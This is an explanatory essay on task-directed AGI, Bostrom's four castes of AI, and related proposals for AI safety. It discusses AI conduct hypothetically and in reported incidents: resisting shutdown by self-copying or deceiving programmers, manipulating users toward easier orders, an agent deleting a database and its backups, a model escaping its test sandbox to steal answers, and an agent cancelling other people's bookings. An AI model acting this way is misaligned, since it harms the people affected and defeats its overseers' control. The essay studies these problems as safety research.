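# Task-directed AGI and the genie: the idea of an AI that carries out one order and stops

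## Why a designer might want an AI that does one job and stops

A task-directed AGI is a proposed kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Its operators would give it one order at a time, such as finding a cure for a disease, rather than a general goal like making the world better. It would carry out the order with limited effort and then stop, and people would decide what to ask for next. Writers on AI risk took up the design because they expected future systems to become more capable than their makers and doubted that anyone knew how to give such a system a full and correct account of what people value. They hoped that a single job would need a much shorter account.

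The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, called such a system a genie. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, called it a task-directed AGI and described it on Arbital, an explanatory website that is now archived. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the founders at first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

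In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a goal for AI far more ambitious than carrying out one order, and in 2007 he published his best-known story about badly worded wishes. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014, and the Arbital pages in 2015 and 2016. In spring 2016 Yudkowsky noted in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* that MIRI and related organizations had recently become more interested in sponsoring work on parts of the design. MIRI issued a research agenda that year. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a different, engineering-heavy programme, which its leaders judged in December 2020 to have largely failed. By January 2024 it was putting policy and public communication ahead of research.

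### Maximizing expected utility

Much of the worry starts from one picture of how a capable AI would choose. A designer writes a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. For each action open to it, the program estimates how probable each outcome is, multiplies the outcome's score by that probability, and adds up the results:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *a* is an action, *o* an outcome and *U* the utility function. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the program takes the action with the highest sum it can find.

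In a 2017 talk at Google, published by MIRI as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained why an AI might overdo a simple task. His example is Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom runs a program whose utility function gives 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The function doesn't reward a second cauldronful, but Soares still thinks the flood in the film is fairly realistic. One reason is that the function leaves out most of what Mickey cares about. Soares's mock version of a human utility function also subtracts 10 points for a flooded workshop and a million for a death. Another reason is that the program maximizes expected utility. If it puts the chance that the cauldron is full at 99.9 percent and has resources to spare, it will look for ways to use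 them to raise that chance slightly.

Ordering an exact number of things does not make an AI stop. The standard cautionary example in this field is the *paperclip maximizer*, an agent that always prefers whichever action it expects to lead to more paperclips, and the obvious repair is to ask for a fixed number. Suppose the order is for exactly 1,000 paperclips, with a utility of 1 if there are exactly 1,000 and 0 otherwise. Expected utility is then the probability that the count is right. The agent makes the paperclips, counts them, and is 99.9 percent sure. A recount that would catch nine in ten mistakes raises that to 99.99 percent, and another raises it to 99.999. Each recount adds only a tenth as much as the one before, but stopping adds nothing, so the agent keeps going. It never makes a 1,001st paperclip, but it builds better scales and cameras to check the count, and perhaps a wall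 to protect the pile.

Bostrom (2012) made this point in a footnote in *The Superintelligent Will* about an agent that wants 32 paperclips. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* explains why the process has no natural end. A careful reasoner never assigns a probability of exactly 1 to a matter of fact, since its cameras may be faulty or its memory corrupt, so some more laborious plan always scores slightly better, up to the most effort the agent can exert.

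Bostrom specified that the agent goes on testing only if doing so has no relevant downside for it. A designer could therefore deduct points for the wire and electricity it uses, and it would stop once another recount lost it more points than it gained. But the designer would then have to set a penalty for everything the agent might use up or damage, and could leave something out, as Mickey did. The designer could instead change how the agent chooses plans. An agent that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95 has no reason to keep improving on it, although, according to Arbital, flooding the workshop would also meet that threshold.

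### Instrumental incentives

The wall around the pile is an example of an instrumental incentive, a reason to want something because it helps with almost any goal. Bostrom's paper names five such incentives. An agent that is still running next year can do more for its goal, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if its designers gave its survival no value. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because it will achieve more of its current goal if its later self still has that goal. The other three are incentives to gain greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

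None of this requires an AI to have feelings about its own existence. Soares borrowed an illustration from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot going to the shop for milk takes the safer of two routes because it can't bring back the milk if it is wrecked. For the same reason, Bostrom was wary of the phrase "basic drives", which Stephen Omohundro had used in two earlier papers. He remarked that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

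Shutting down an AI that maximizes a score can be difficult. The broom's expected score falls if Mickey shuts it down while the cauldron may still be leaking, so a program that maximizes the score and models its surroundings well enough to predict this has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Soares suggested that it might copy itself to the internet or trick its programmers into thinking it is safer than it is. Removing this incentive has become a research problem in its own right.

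Bostrom argues that greater intelligence would not necessarily lead a system to dismiss endless recounting as silly. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction and planning, so a better planner with the paperclip goal would only be better at ensuring that the paperclips exist.

This is a philosophical argument about idealized agents, without experiments, and Bostrom hedged it. An agent that lacks easy ways to gather resources may not find it worth the effort. One that has rivals of similar power may find the resources already taken. And even if we know that an agent has reason to seek resources, we can't tell from that alone which actions it will choose. He argues that the incentives are strongest for a system with no serious competitor.

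### Fast takeoff and the decisive lead

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both considered it a real possibility that the first very capable AI would have no serious competitor. The underlying idea, the "intelligence explosion", goes back to the statistician I. J. Good around 1960. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote in a survey of the problem that an AI that improves itself could become so much more powerful than people that they could not stop it from achieving its goals. In a *fast takeoff*, this happens too quickly for others to catch up. Bostrom wrote that the first superintelligence might then gain a decisive advantage, enough to shape the future according to its preferences.

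Soares gave several reasons to expect large and rapid gains. The human brain is nowhere near the physical limits on computing hardware. A large company can buy a promising start-up and multiply its computing power overnight. A system might also jump ahead when it first gets wide access to the internet, or when it begins to propose improvements to its own design.

John Danaher, discussing Bostrom's book for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, explained that if an AI had a decisive lead, even a minor error in its goal could cause a disaster, because nobody else would have the power to check it. Soares compared the situation to launching a space probe. Engineers can send corrections after launch, but only if the antenna, the receiver and the code that applies corrections all work. Developers who believe they have only one chance therefore have good reason to ask for as little as possible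 on the first attempt. With such a lead, a single well-chosen order might also be enough to change humanity's prospects, which Yudkowsky called a pivotal act.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed this assumption early on. He doubted that one project would outrun everybody else, and expected progress to spread across many firms and the wider economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his exchange with Yudkowsky ("foom" is slang for a fast takeoff). If Hanson is right and many capable systems arrive gradually, the others may help contain the damage from a faulty one, and the first machine's first order matters much less.

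### The Outcome Pump

Asking an AI for little doesn't protect anyone if even a small request can go badly wrong. In 2004, Yudkowsky warned in passing that a genie was best kept in a locked box unless it attended to what its owner really wanted. His *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gave the first careful explanation of why in 2007, and described an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump.

The pump is a mindless device containing a small time machine, which resets time with a probability that depends on what happens, so some futures survive more often than others. If it resets 99 percent of the time when a coin lands heads and 1 percent of the time when the coin lands tails, the odds of tails go from even to 99 to 1. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, is outside a burning building, and the owner's elderly mother is trapped inside. The pump does not take requests in English, so the owner holds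 up a photograph to identify the mother and sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building.

The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. She is now a long way from the centre of the building.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button and resets almost every future in which the owner presses it. But a burning beam falls on the owner before they can reach the button, so nothing triggers a reset.

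If the owner could go back and forbid explosions, the mother might instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. More rules could exclude that and whatever happens next, but the list has no obvious end, because the owner wanted her alive, unhurt and not terrified, rather than far away. The owner would also accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a neighbour. Yudkowsky thought that a complete description of such judgements would be finite but very long, and concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

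He argues that people miss this because they never consider the plans they would hate. Blowing up the house would not occur to a human rescuer, but a search process has no such filter. Soares cited a real, harmless case in which the researchers Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary program to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The program left the chip's capacitor unused and turned the circuit tracks into a radio that picked up a signal from the test equipment and played it back.

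In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky said the pump story is about how much information human values contain, and so how much a designer would have to get into an AI's goals. He denied that it predicted AI would fail to understand what people want, as some later readers had thought, and pointed out that the pump is not an AI. Soares likewise distinguished what a system knows from what it aims at, saying that an AI can learn a great deal about human concepts as part of its model of the world without that knowledge changing its utility function. A rescuer that understood the owner perfectly would therefore still be dangerous if its only goal were distance.

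### Coherent extrapolated volition

If a wish is safe only when it covers all of morality, a designer might try to give the AI all of morality. Yudkowsky (2004) had already sketched a way to do this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV). He proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish they were.

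In his simplest illustration, a man called Fred chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him, since he asked for it only because he guessed wrong. To *extrapolate* Fred's volition is to work out what he would choose if he knew the facts, had thought for longer, or had outgrown a hatred he disowns. The AI would do this for everyone and act where the results *cohere*, meaning where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. This differs from a majority vote because a strong and settled preference among 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60 percent.

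Yudkowsky wanted to avoid a list of moral principles drawn up by programmers. He argued that human psychology has hundreds of drives, and that an AI following ten commandments would disregard everything they left out. Such a list would also permanently fix the moral views of its time. CEV was to be only a starting point, which extrapolated humanity could rewrite or switch off. If a young AI found people's wishes too chaotic to predict, it was to call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. Yudkowsky wrote that the scheme was unfinished and that he might scrap it in 2005, but he did not. In the December 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that his opposition to programming in the designers' favourite values was the first, middle and last thing he had to say about the subject, and he pointed readers to the 2004 paper.

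By the middle of the 2010s, Yudkowsky no longer thought anyone should try CEV first. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* keeps CEV as the ideal for a team that is extremely confident that it can align an AI with complicated goals, but recommends a task-directed AGI for the first attempt. Under CEV, a system would pursue an open-ended mission without further orders. CEV would also depend on inventions that nobody had made yet. A team might first need a system that could learn to do what its operators know they mean, and only then could they tell it to carry out CEV. With AGI perhaps twenty years away or less, getting all of this right on the first try seemed improbable. CEV became a goal that a project's members could agree on in advance for their second AI, after the first had dealt with the immediate danger.

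Taken at full strength, Yudkowsky's 2007 Outcome Pump argument rules out task-directed AGI too, since he held then that a genie is safe only if it shares all its owner's standards of judgement. The later position is a bet that a limited job needs less than that. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, telling an AI what counts as curing cancer, without killing the patients or causing other harm, might be simpler than telling it everything people value. The expected gain, according to the same page, is at most a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

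## Bostrom's oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided advanced AI into four broad types, which he called castes. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world without further orders and pursues broad, perhaps very long-range goals. A tool works like ordinary software and has no goals of its own. He compared them as approaches to the control problem, which is how the builders of a superintelligence could keep it from doing harm.

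Earlier in the book, Bostrom had described several methods of controlling an AI. *Boxing* isolates it physically and lets information out only through a narrow channel. *Stunting* restricts its computing power or its data. Both limit what the AI can do. *Domesticity* limits its aims, by giving it goals of such small scope that it has little reason to do anything outside its job. Bostrom thought the castes differed a good deal in how well boxing and domesticity would work on them.

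| Caste | What goes in | What comes out | Boxing | Domesticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A question | An answer | Applies fully | Applies fully |
| Genie | A command | Changes in the world, then a pause | Applies in part | Applies in part |
| Sovereign | A mandate, set once | Open-ended action | Does not apply | Hardly applies |
| Tool | Data and a request | The result of a computation | May apply, depending on the design | No goals to limit, if it works as intended |

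### Oracles

An oracle has the least contact with the world. Bostrom counted the pocket calculator as a narrow oracle, superhuman at arithmetic but unable to do anything else. Designers could restrict a more general oracle to mathematics, or let it answer only with yes, no or a probability. He thought an oracle could be useful even if its goals differed from its owner's, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, anyone can check the factors of a number by multiplying them. The owner could also put the same question to several oracles and compare the answers.

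Many important questions have no such check. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed studying this difficulty in chess, because programs already play it far better than people. Each player gets one oracle, which recommends moves but may be trying to make the player lose. The chance of a hostile oracle is high enough that a player who always obeyed would do worse than one who never listened. The experiment would test whether any strategy beats ignoring the oracle, such as following only advice the player can understand, and whether it still works as the oracle gets stronger. The paper describes the oracle approach as only moderately promising, and likely to work for a short time at best.

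Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, had already examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. One reason is that people act on its answers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that an oracle whose only goal is to minimize its future prediction error has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to steer its users towards questions with predictable answers. Suppose someone asks how many customers will withdraw their savings from a certain bank tomorrow. On an ordinary day, the exact number is hard to guess. If the oracle answers "nearly all of them" and the newspapers print it, the resulting panic will make the answer right.

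A later design, the *counterfactual oracle*, removes this incentive by changing when the oracle earns its score. A random device occasionally hides the answer from everybody. On those occasions a program waits for the true result, compares it with the hidden answer and awards a score. When people do read the answer, the oracle earns nothing. If *E* is the event that the answer stays hidden, *x* the true result and *S* the scoring rule, the expected score of an answer *a* is

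$$\Pr(E)\;\mathbb{E}\left[S(a,x)\mid E\right]$$

As long as the oracle can't influence the device, its best answer is the most accurate prediction for a world in which nobody reads it, so it gains nothing by giving an answer that would start a bank run. But the method works only for questions whose true answer comes out later without anyone having acted on the oracle's answer, so it suits a forecast better than a plan for curing a disease.

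Yudkowsky disputed the common suggestion that an oracle would need no goals, in an old reply that Katja Grace quoted in *Superintelligence 15*, her notes for one week of an online reading group she ran on Bostrom's book. Telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, he wrote, because the work that makes it possible goes on in the background. A superintelligent oracle would have to plan what to learn and then pick one good answer out of an immense number of possible ones. He thought this would take a powerful search towards a narrow target, whether or not the builders called that target a goal.

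Bostrom expected a fully general oracle to be about as hard to build as general AI. In *Superintelligence* he added that anyone who could build such an oracle could probably also build an AI with a decent grasp of both what people say and what they mean. If so, understanding a command may not be the main obstacle to a safe genie.

### Genies

A genie has to act, so its developers can't isolate it as thoroughly as an oracle. An AI ordered to cure a disease needs laboratories, or at least people who will run experiments for it. The developers could confine it anyway, but Bostrom thought they might then do better to give it less access from the start, ask it for blueprints and do the building themselves.

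The simplest genie follows the literal words of a command. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump works this way, except that it follows a setting instead of words. Bostrom thought a better genie would work out what its owner meant and do that. Such a "super-butler" would understand that an order to get someone out of a burning house means getting her out alive, without needing a rule about explosions. A superintelligent genie could probably learn this by observing people, but its designers would still have to give it a motive to act on what it had learned.

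One precaution is a preview, in which the genie describes the likely outcome of a command and asks for confirmation before acting. This would have saved the mother in the story, since the owner would have refused any plan that began with a gas explosion. But a real plan may have many consequences spread over years, and the genie has to choose which to mention. Grace pointed out that if the genie misunderstands what the owner cares about, the same misunderstanding will affect the summary. A preview helps most when the genie is unsure whether something would bother the owner. It does little if the genie doesn't know where it is wrong about the owner's values.

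The owner could also give a large command in stages and look at the results of each before ordering the next. People could then inspect what the genie has done instead of relying on its account of the future. This requires the early stages to be reversible and any mistakes to be visible by the time of inspection. Inspections in the first month would miss damage that appears only ten years later.

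Bostrom also considered a genie that refuses to obey if it predicts a disaster. It would need at least a rough standard for what counts as a disaster, and a rough one is what he had in mind. Such a standard could be much simpler than a full account of human values, since it only has to separate plans that may go ahead from those that may not. A rule against plans expected to kill more than a thousand people would stop some appalling commands, but not a plan that leaves everyone alive in a world they hate. To refine the standard enough to rule out cases like that, the designers would have to specify most of what people value.

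Bostrom's argument that little separates a super-butler from a sovereign is the one that matters most for task-directed AGI. A sovereign could have the goal of following the spirit of the commands its makers would have given a genie. Being superintelligent, it could guess those commands well and ask its makers whenever that would help, so in practice it would behave much like a genie. A genie, in turn, may be able to predict its owner's next command, and then it is unclear what anyone gains by making it wait to hear the command. Both machines need a good grasp of what people mean and a reliable motive to act on it. The makers of a sovereign could also add a preview, so having one does not distinguish a genie from a sovereign.

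Bostrom thought that being able to tell a genie to stop was mostly an illusory advantage. A stop command works if the genie has made a mistake and still accepts new orders. But a genie whose final goal is to complete the current order will treat the command as an obstacle, as Mickey's broom would.

Bostrom was right that a genie doesn't escape the problem of motives, but his argument gives less support to the claim that waiting for real commands is worthless. Suppose a sovereign guesses each command correctly 99 percent of the time. Over 100 commands, the chance that it never guesses wrong is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. A genie that waits for each command makes none of these mistakes. Bostrom's sovereign would ask its makers when it was unsure, but neither asking nor a preview helps when it is confident and wrong.

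The size of the command also matters. A genie ordered to end poverty forever may never finish, which would leave its owner no chance to reconsider between orders and make it nearly a sovereign. If the job takes a week, its makers have to get much less right beforehand, and they can learn from the result before giving another order. Yudkowsky's later design allows only limited orders like this. The gap between genie and sovereign can then be fairly wide, provided the genie stops when the job is done. The example of the AI that endlessly recounts its paperclips suggests that it won't stop by default.

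### Sovereigns and the people who give orders

A sovereign gets its mandate once, and after that its makers have few ways to control it. They can't box it, since its purpose is to act widely. They have to get its goals right on the first attempt, because it will keep acting on them even if they are wrong. Those goals have to reflect what is good for people, rather than what someone asked for. A sovereign would be the type of AI to carry out coherent extrapolated volition.

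Bostrom declined to rank the sovereign as the most dangerous caste and the oracle as the safest. An oracle or genie gives great power to whoever commands it, perhaps enough for a decisive lead over everyone else, and offers only limited protection if that person is foolish or malicious. An oracle that worked perfectly could tell a dictator how to stay in power forever. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer who joined the discussion of *Superintelligence 15*, listed rulers from Henry VIII to Stalin and concluded that a machine with enough autonomy to refuse a genocidal command might be preferable to an obedient one.

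A sovereign that is already running would be immune to this, because nobody could seize it and give it new orders. Its makers could also have it carry out an arrangement that people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, before they knew whether they would be rich or poor under it. A genie's operator, by contrast, knows that they hold the power and may be tempted to use it for themselves.

A genie that can refuse commands trades some obedience for protection against its operator. The more often it overrules a foolish command, the more its behaviour depends on the designers' standard rather than the operator's judgement. Bostrom also worried about modest goals, because a domesticated genie is still a powerful agent whose goals differ from human ones, and its designers have to trust that the difference stays harmless. A sovereign with the right values would not have this weakness, but nobody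 knows how to build one.

The castes also differ little in what they could eventually achieve. The owner of an oracle can ask how to do something and then follow the instructions, or ask for the source code of a genie. The owner of a genie can order it only to answer questions. Choosing an oracle therefore limits what the machine does directly, but not what people can do with it. The choice also reduces speed, as Grace observed. A genie that needs approval once a day may be slowed only a little, but one whose owner has to understand every internal decision would be too slow to compete with systems that need no approval.

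### Karnofsky's case for tools

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He argued that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Even if it designed a goal for an AGI and had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the argument that the goal was safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the AGI was then switched on. In his experience, complex plans that get no feedback along the way usually fail.

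Karnofsky's alternative was a tool, and his example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and ask again. Karnofsky wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed body of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user what the action is, what it would probably lead to and what else scored well. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in almost any modern software and leave out the instruction to act.

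Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an oracle, which the institute usually described as an agent in a box, with its own aims and owners who hoped to contain it. A tool has no aims, so in his view it has no reason to deceive anyone about its results. It can misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but the user can still look through the list.

He also answered the objection that AGI would come from a program that rewrites itself, and that such a program would inevitably become an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and then stop, leaving a better tool. Others worried that a tool would have to collect data to score its options. He answered that it could instead report what data it lacks and let people decide. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and conceded that the institute had published no clear argument on tool AI.

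Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that gives a programmer very little guidance. Karnofsky had sketched a program that loops over all possible actions, predicts the result of each and reports the best. Google Maps doesn't check every route, and no program could check every plan for curing a disease. Finding good plans for new problems takes original research. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube, for which researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position requires at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20. A planner that can do work like that is much more than a route finder, even if it never carries out a plan itself.

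The tool's report to the user poses another problem. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, people may be unable to check whether the protein folds as predicted. The designers could require explanations that people understand, but they would then have to define understanding, and the program would search for whatever satisfies the definition. One reader gave the example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The tool answers that the disease is incurable and death is certain. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone and the prediction was accurate.

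Grace offered a partial solution in *Superintelligence 16*, her notes for the following week, by distinguishing a search for a plan from a search for a message. If a program scores messages by how many paperclips result from sending them, persuasive lies will score well. If it scores plans by how many paperclips would result if someone carried them out, sounding attractive doesn't raise a plan's score. An appalling plan can still rank first, but the user can reject it. The remaining danger is that the user may not notice what is wrong with a harmful plan that looks harmless.

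Bostrom sided mostly with Yudkowsky in the book. Ordinary software is predictable partly because its programmers know how to solve the problem and write the solution down. A superintelligent tool would have to search for solutions that nobody knows, and a powerful search can find a method that its users would never have wanted. One of his examples is the evolved circuit that picked up a radio signal instead of producing its own. The tool might also plan how to carry out its search, including how to get more computing power, and it would then behave like an agent although nobody had designed it as one. Bostrom argued that an openly agent-like system could be easier to predict, because its designers could keep its values separate from its beliefs and examine both.

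Neither side had a system to test. Karnofsky was right that a program which only displays results is easier to correct than one that acts on them. Yudkowsky's objections are strongest for plans that no human can check, which are also the plans for which people would most want a superintelligence.

### Drexler's AI services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thought all four castes were based on a mistaken picture of AI as a single mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed looking instead at how people produce AI systems and what those systems do. Companies develop systems that perform tasks, such as translating a text or designing a part. He called the end point *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that together can do any task, including developing new services. In his account, an agent is one product among others, and general ability belongs to the whole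 collection.

On this account, AI can progress rapidly without a machine that rewrites itself. AI research also consists of tasks, and as services take over more of them, each improvement speeds up the next. By the time anyone could build a self-improving agent, the world would already have general superintelligent services, so the agent would offer little that those services didn't.

The services would also have bounded jobs. A translation system may benefit from knowing a great deal about the world, but it uses the knowledge to translate. Drexler used Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis to argue that a very intelligent system can have a small goal, and that some goals give a system no reason to seek resources or protect itself. For a large job such as designing an aircraft, different services would propose designs and criticize them, and people would choose among the results. This resembles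 a genie that takes its orders in stages, except that no single system plans the whole job.

Drexler didn't claim this would solve the control problem. He warned that AI services could help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build, and he called for further study of how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging. His weakest claim was that general agents offer no compelling value. An agent that takes on a whole job saves its user the work of dividing up the job and supervising the parts, and many users will accept some risk for that. Karnofsky and Bostrom's readers had discussed this pressure to build agents years earlier. Developers have since built many general agents, although they also use AI services much as Drexler described.

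### Chatbots and software agents

By Bostrom's definitions, a chatbot is an oracle and an agent that acts through other software is a genie. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) classified OpenAI's products this way. It counted ChatGPT, a question-answering system released in November 2022, as an oracle. It counted Custom GPTs, which OpenAI released a year later and which users could connect to actions in other programs, as genies.

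That step was short because one language model can serve in both roles. The model produces text, and a surrounding program either displays the text or runs it as a command. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate the calculation from the action, but they can rejoin them just as easily. Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, had asked him in 2011 whether extending a tool into a general AI would be trivial. For present systems, the caste mostly describes how people have set up a model and how closely they supervise it.

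In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) describe three incidents from that year in which an agent completed its task in an alarming way. In April an agent hit a problem during a routine job and deleted a company's database and all its backups. In July OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test, and the model escaped its isolated environment onto the open internet and broke into another company to steal the answers. In a case reported in August, a third agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. Raghavan and Schneier attribute the trouble in genie stories to the gap between the stated wish and the intended one.

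The gym agent was a fairly literal genie, although current models can usually explain why a person would object to cancelling strangers' bookings. Bostrom expected boxing to be only partly effective for a system that acts, and it failed in the hacking test, which the developers had set up themselves. None of these systems had the decisive lead that worried him, and people could repair the damage or at least find out about it.

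The castes fit less well when an agent works for days under a broad instruction. It has received a command, so it is a genie, but it may make hundreds of decisions before anyone checks its work. Grace handles such cases better in her notes by placing the castes on two scales, one for how far a system pursues goals and one for how much continuing say people have in what it does. She remarked that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign if it worked without supervision, however small its ambitions.

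The meaning of "tool" has also shifted. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses "Tool AI" for systems that stay under human control because they don't combine high autonomy, generality and capability. The term covers passive oracles, which Bostrom had put in a separate caste. The book suggests building oracles that avoid questions about what to do, and it warns that a tool can still be dangerous, as a chainsaw is.

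In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system close to the oracle. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its training would reward good explanations, whereas developers train chatbots to imitate human writing and give answers that people like. Bengio hoped that it could help with research and act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the estimate was too high. The combination works like Bostrom's refusing genie, except that a different machine makes the judgement. Someone still has to define serious harm, and the estimates have to be right about actions that no human has tried. If a user repeatedly asked the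 system which action would best achieve some goal and carried out each answer, the result would also be an agent.

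## The Arbital design for a task-directed AGI

Yudkowsky's version of the genie limits the size of a command, which Bostrom's definition does not. On Arbital, he worked out what an order must be like for an AI to finish it, and what else the AI would have to get right while carrying it out. As a test case, he wrote in March 2016 that a safe task-directed AGI is one that people can safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink.

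### What counts as a task

Arbital defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with a limited amount of effort. Making as many paperclips as possible fails on all three counts. The limit on effort is the hardest to secure. Suppose Mickey tells his broom to have the cauldron full by 1 p.m. The cauldron takes up little space and the deadline limits the time. But a broom that maximizes expected utility will still try to make success more certain, so it may face an endless series of plans, each more laborious than the last, with

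$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi_1]<\mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi_2]<\mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi_3]<\dots$$

An order is a task only if the AI's way of choosing plans produces no such series. The same order can be a task for a broom that accepts any plan with a 95 percent chance of success, but not for one that maximizes that chance. Arbital extends the test to every process inside the AI. A broom with a properly limited order might still contain a routine that tries to use the broom's memory as efficiently as possible, and that routine has no natural end either.

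By this standard, painting all the cars on Earth pink is not yet a task. Factories build tens of millions of new cars a year, so the order needs a cut-off date. It also needs a tolerance, because the world has more than a billion cars, and an AI that had to paint every one could spend centuries searching for those at the bottom of lakes. An order to paint 99 percent of the cars registered on a certain day, with 95 percent confidence, comes much closer to being a task.

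The word "task" describes how much the AI tries to do, but doesn't specify how closely people supervise it. One reader commented on Arbital that the name had suggested a machine without autonomy, when Yudkowsky apparently meant an agent that could work on its own but would accept a good-enough result.

### Four reasons to expect an easier problem

Yudkowsky gave four reasons why a task-directed AGI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. Each depends on something the developers would still have to achieve.

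One is that the AI can consult its users before and during the job, for example to ask whether a pickup truck counts as a car or whether to leave alone a 1962 Ferrari in a museum. This helps only if the AI recognizes that the case is ambiguous, and *user querying* lists many other ways the exchange can fail. The AI may flag so many possible problems that the harmful one isn't among the thousand its users have time to check. It may be unable to explain a problem, much as a professional Go player may be unable to show a beginner why a move is bad. If the users have to take its warnings on trust, they might as well tell it to avoid everything it flags. Rejecting one poisonous paint may also teach the AI to choose a similar one whose danger its users don't recognize.

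Asking also gives the AI a reason to influence the answer. As Yudkowsky noted in *User manipulation*, an AI that follows instructions will by default expect more success if it gets easier ones. It would do better, for example, if it persuaded its users to want only one street's cars painted. To forbid manipulation, its designers would first have to define it. According to a later essay, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, people's goals are partly unsettled and change with what they hear, and nobody has found a principled line between manipulating someone and giving them good advice.

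Another reason is that a limited job needs only limited abilities. Painting cars takes some knowledge of paint, vehicles and roads, but none of viruses. Arbital's *Limited AGI* proposes not running a dangerous search at all, which is simpler than running it and ensuring it returns the right answer. Arbital's *Minimality principle* applies this to the choice of plan, arguing that the first AGI should carry out whichever plan requires the least amount of dangerous thinking, even if another plan looks less risky from outside. For most routine work, the AGI might search for methods within one field. It would need its operators' permission to search across every field it knows, and they would check the result before it went further.

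This is difficult for two reasons. Greater ability helps with almost any job, so the incentive to acquire it would appear throughout the system, and the designers would have to remove it everywhere. General intelligence also isn't divided into hand-built modules for subjects such as cars and planes, so designers can't simply make an AGI better at thinking about one than the other. A program that maximizes expected utility has no "drive" or "emotion" component to leave out, which many people have proposed as a way to keep an AI unambitious.

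A task also ends, so people can inspect the pink cars before they order anything else. This assumes that the AI doesn't keep trying to make success more certain, as the maximizing broom does, and that it leaves nothing harmful behind. A broom with a proper task could fill the cauldron by 1 p.m. and then destroy the world, because the order doesn't restrict what happens after 1 p.m.

Finally, Yudkowsky hoped that people could describe one job more easily than everything they value. The job has to be small enough to describe but important enough to justify the risk of building the AI, and he proposed pivotal acts as jobs of this kind. Painting cars pink is small enough but not important enough, and a more useful job would probably affect more of the things people care about.

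How much users have to describe also depends on how well the AI already understands them. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* has six levels. At the lowest, the AI knows nothing about human wishes. If told to cure a cancer, it may propose a plan that removes the tumour but kills the patient, and its users have to veto every such plan. At the second level, it knows that people care about health, so it proposes fewer plans of that sort. At the third, it keeps a model of what its users believe and tells them when it expects something they don't. At the fourth, it works out people's wishes from their behaviour, and at the fifth, it notices when a further fact might change their minds. The top level is extrapolated volition.

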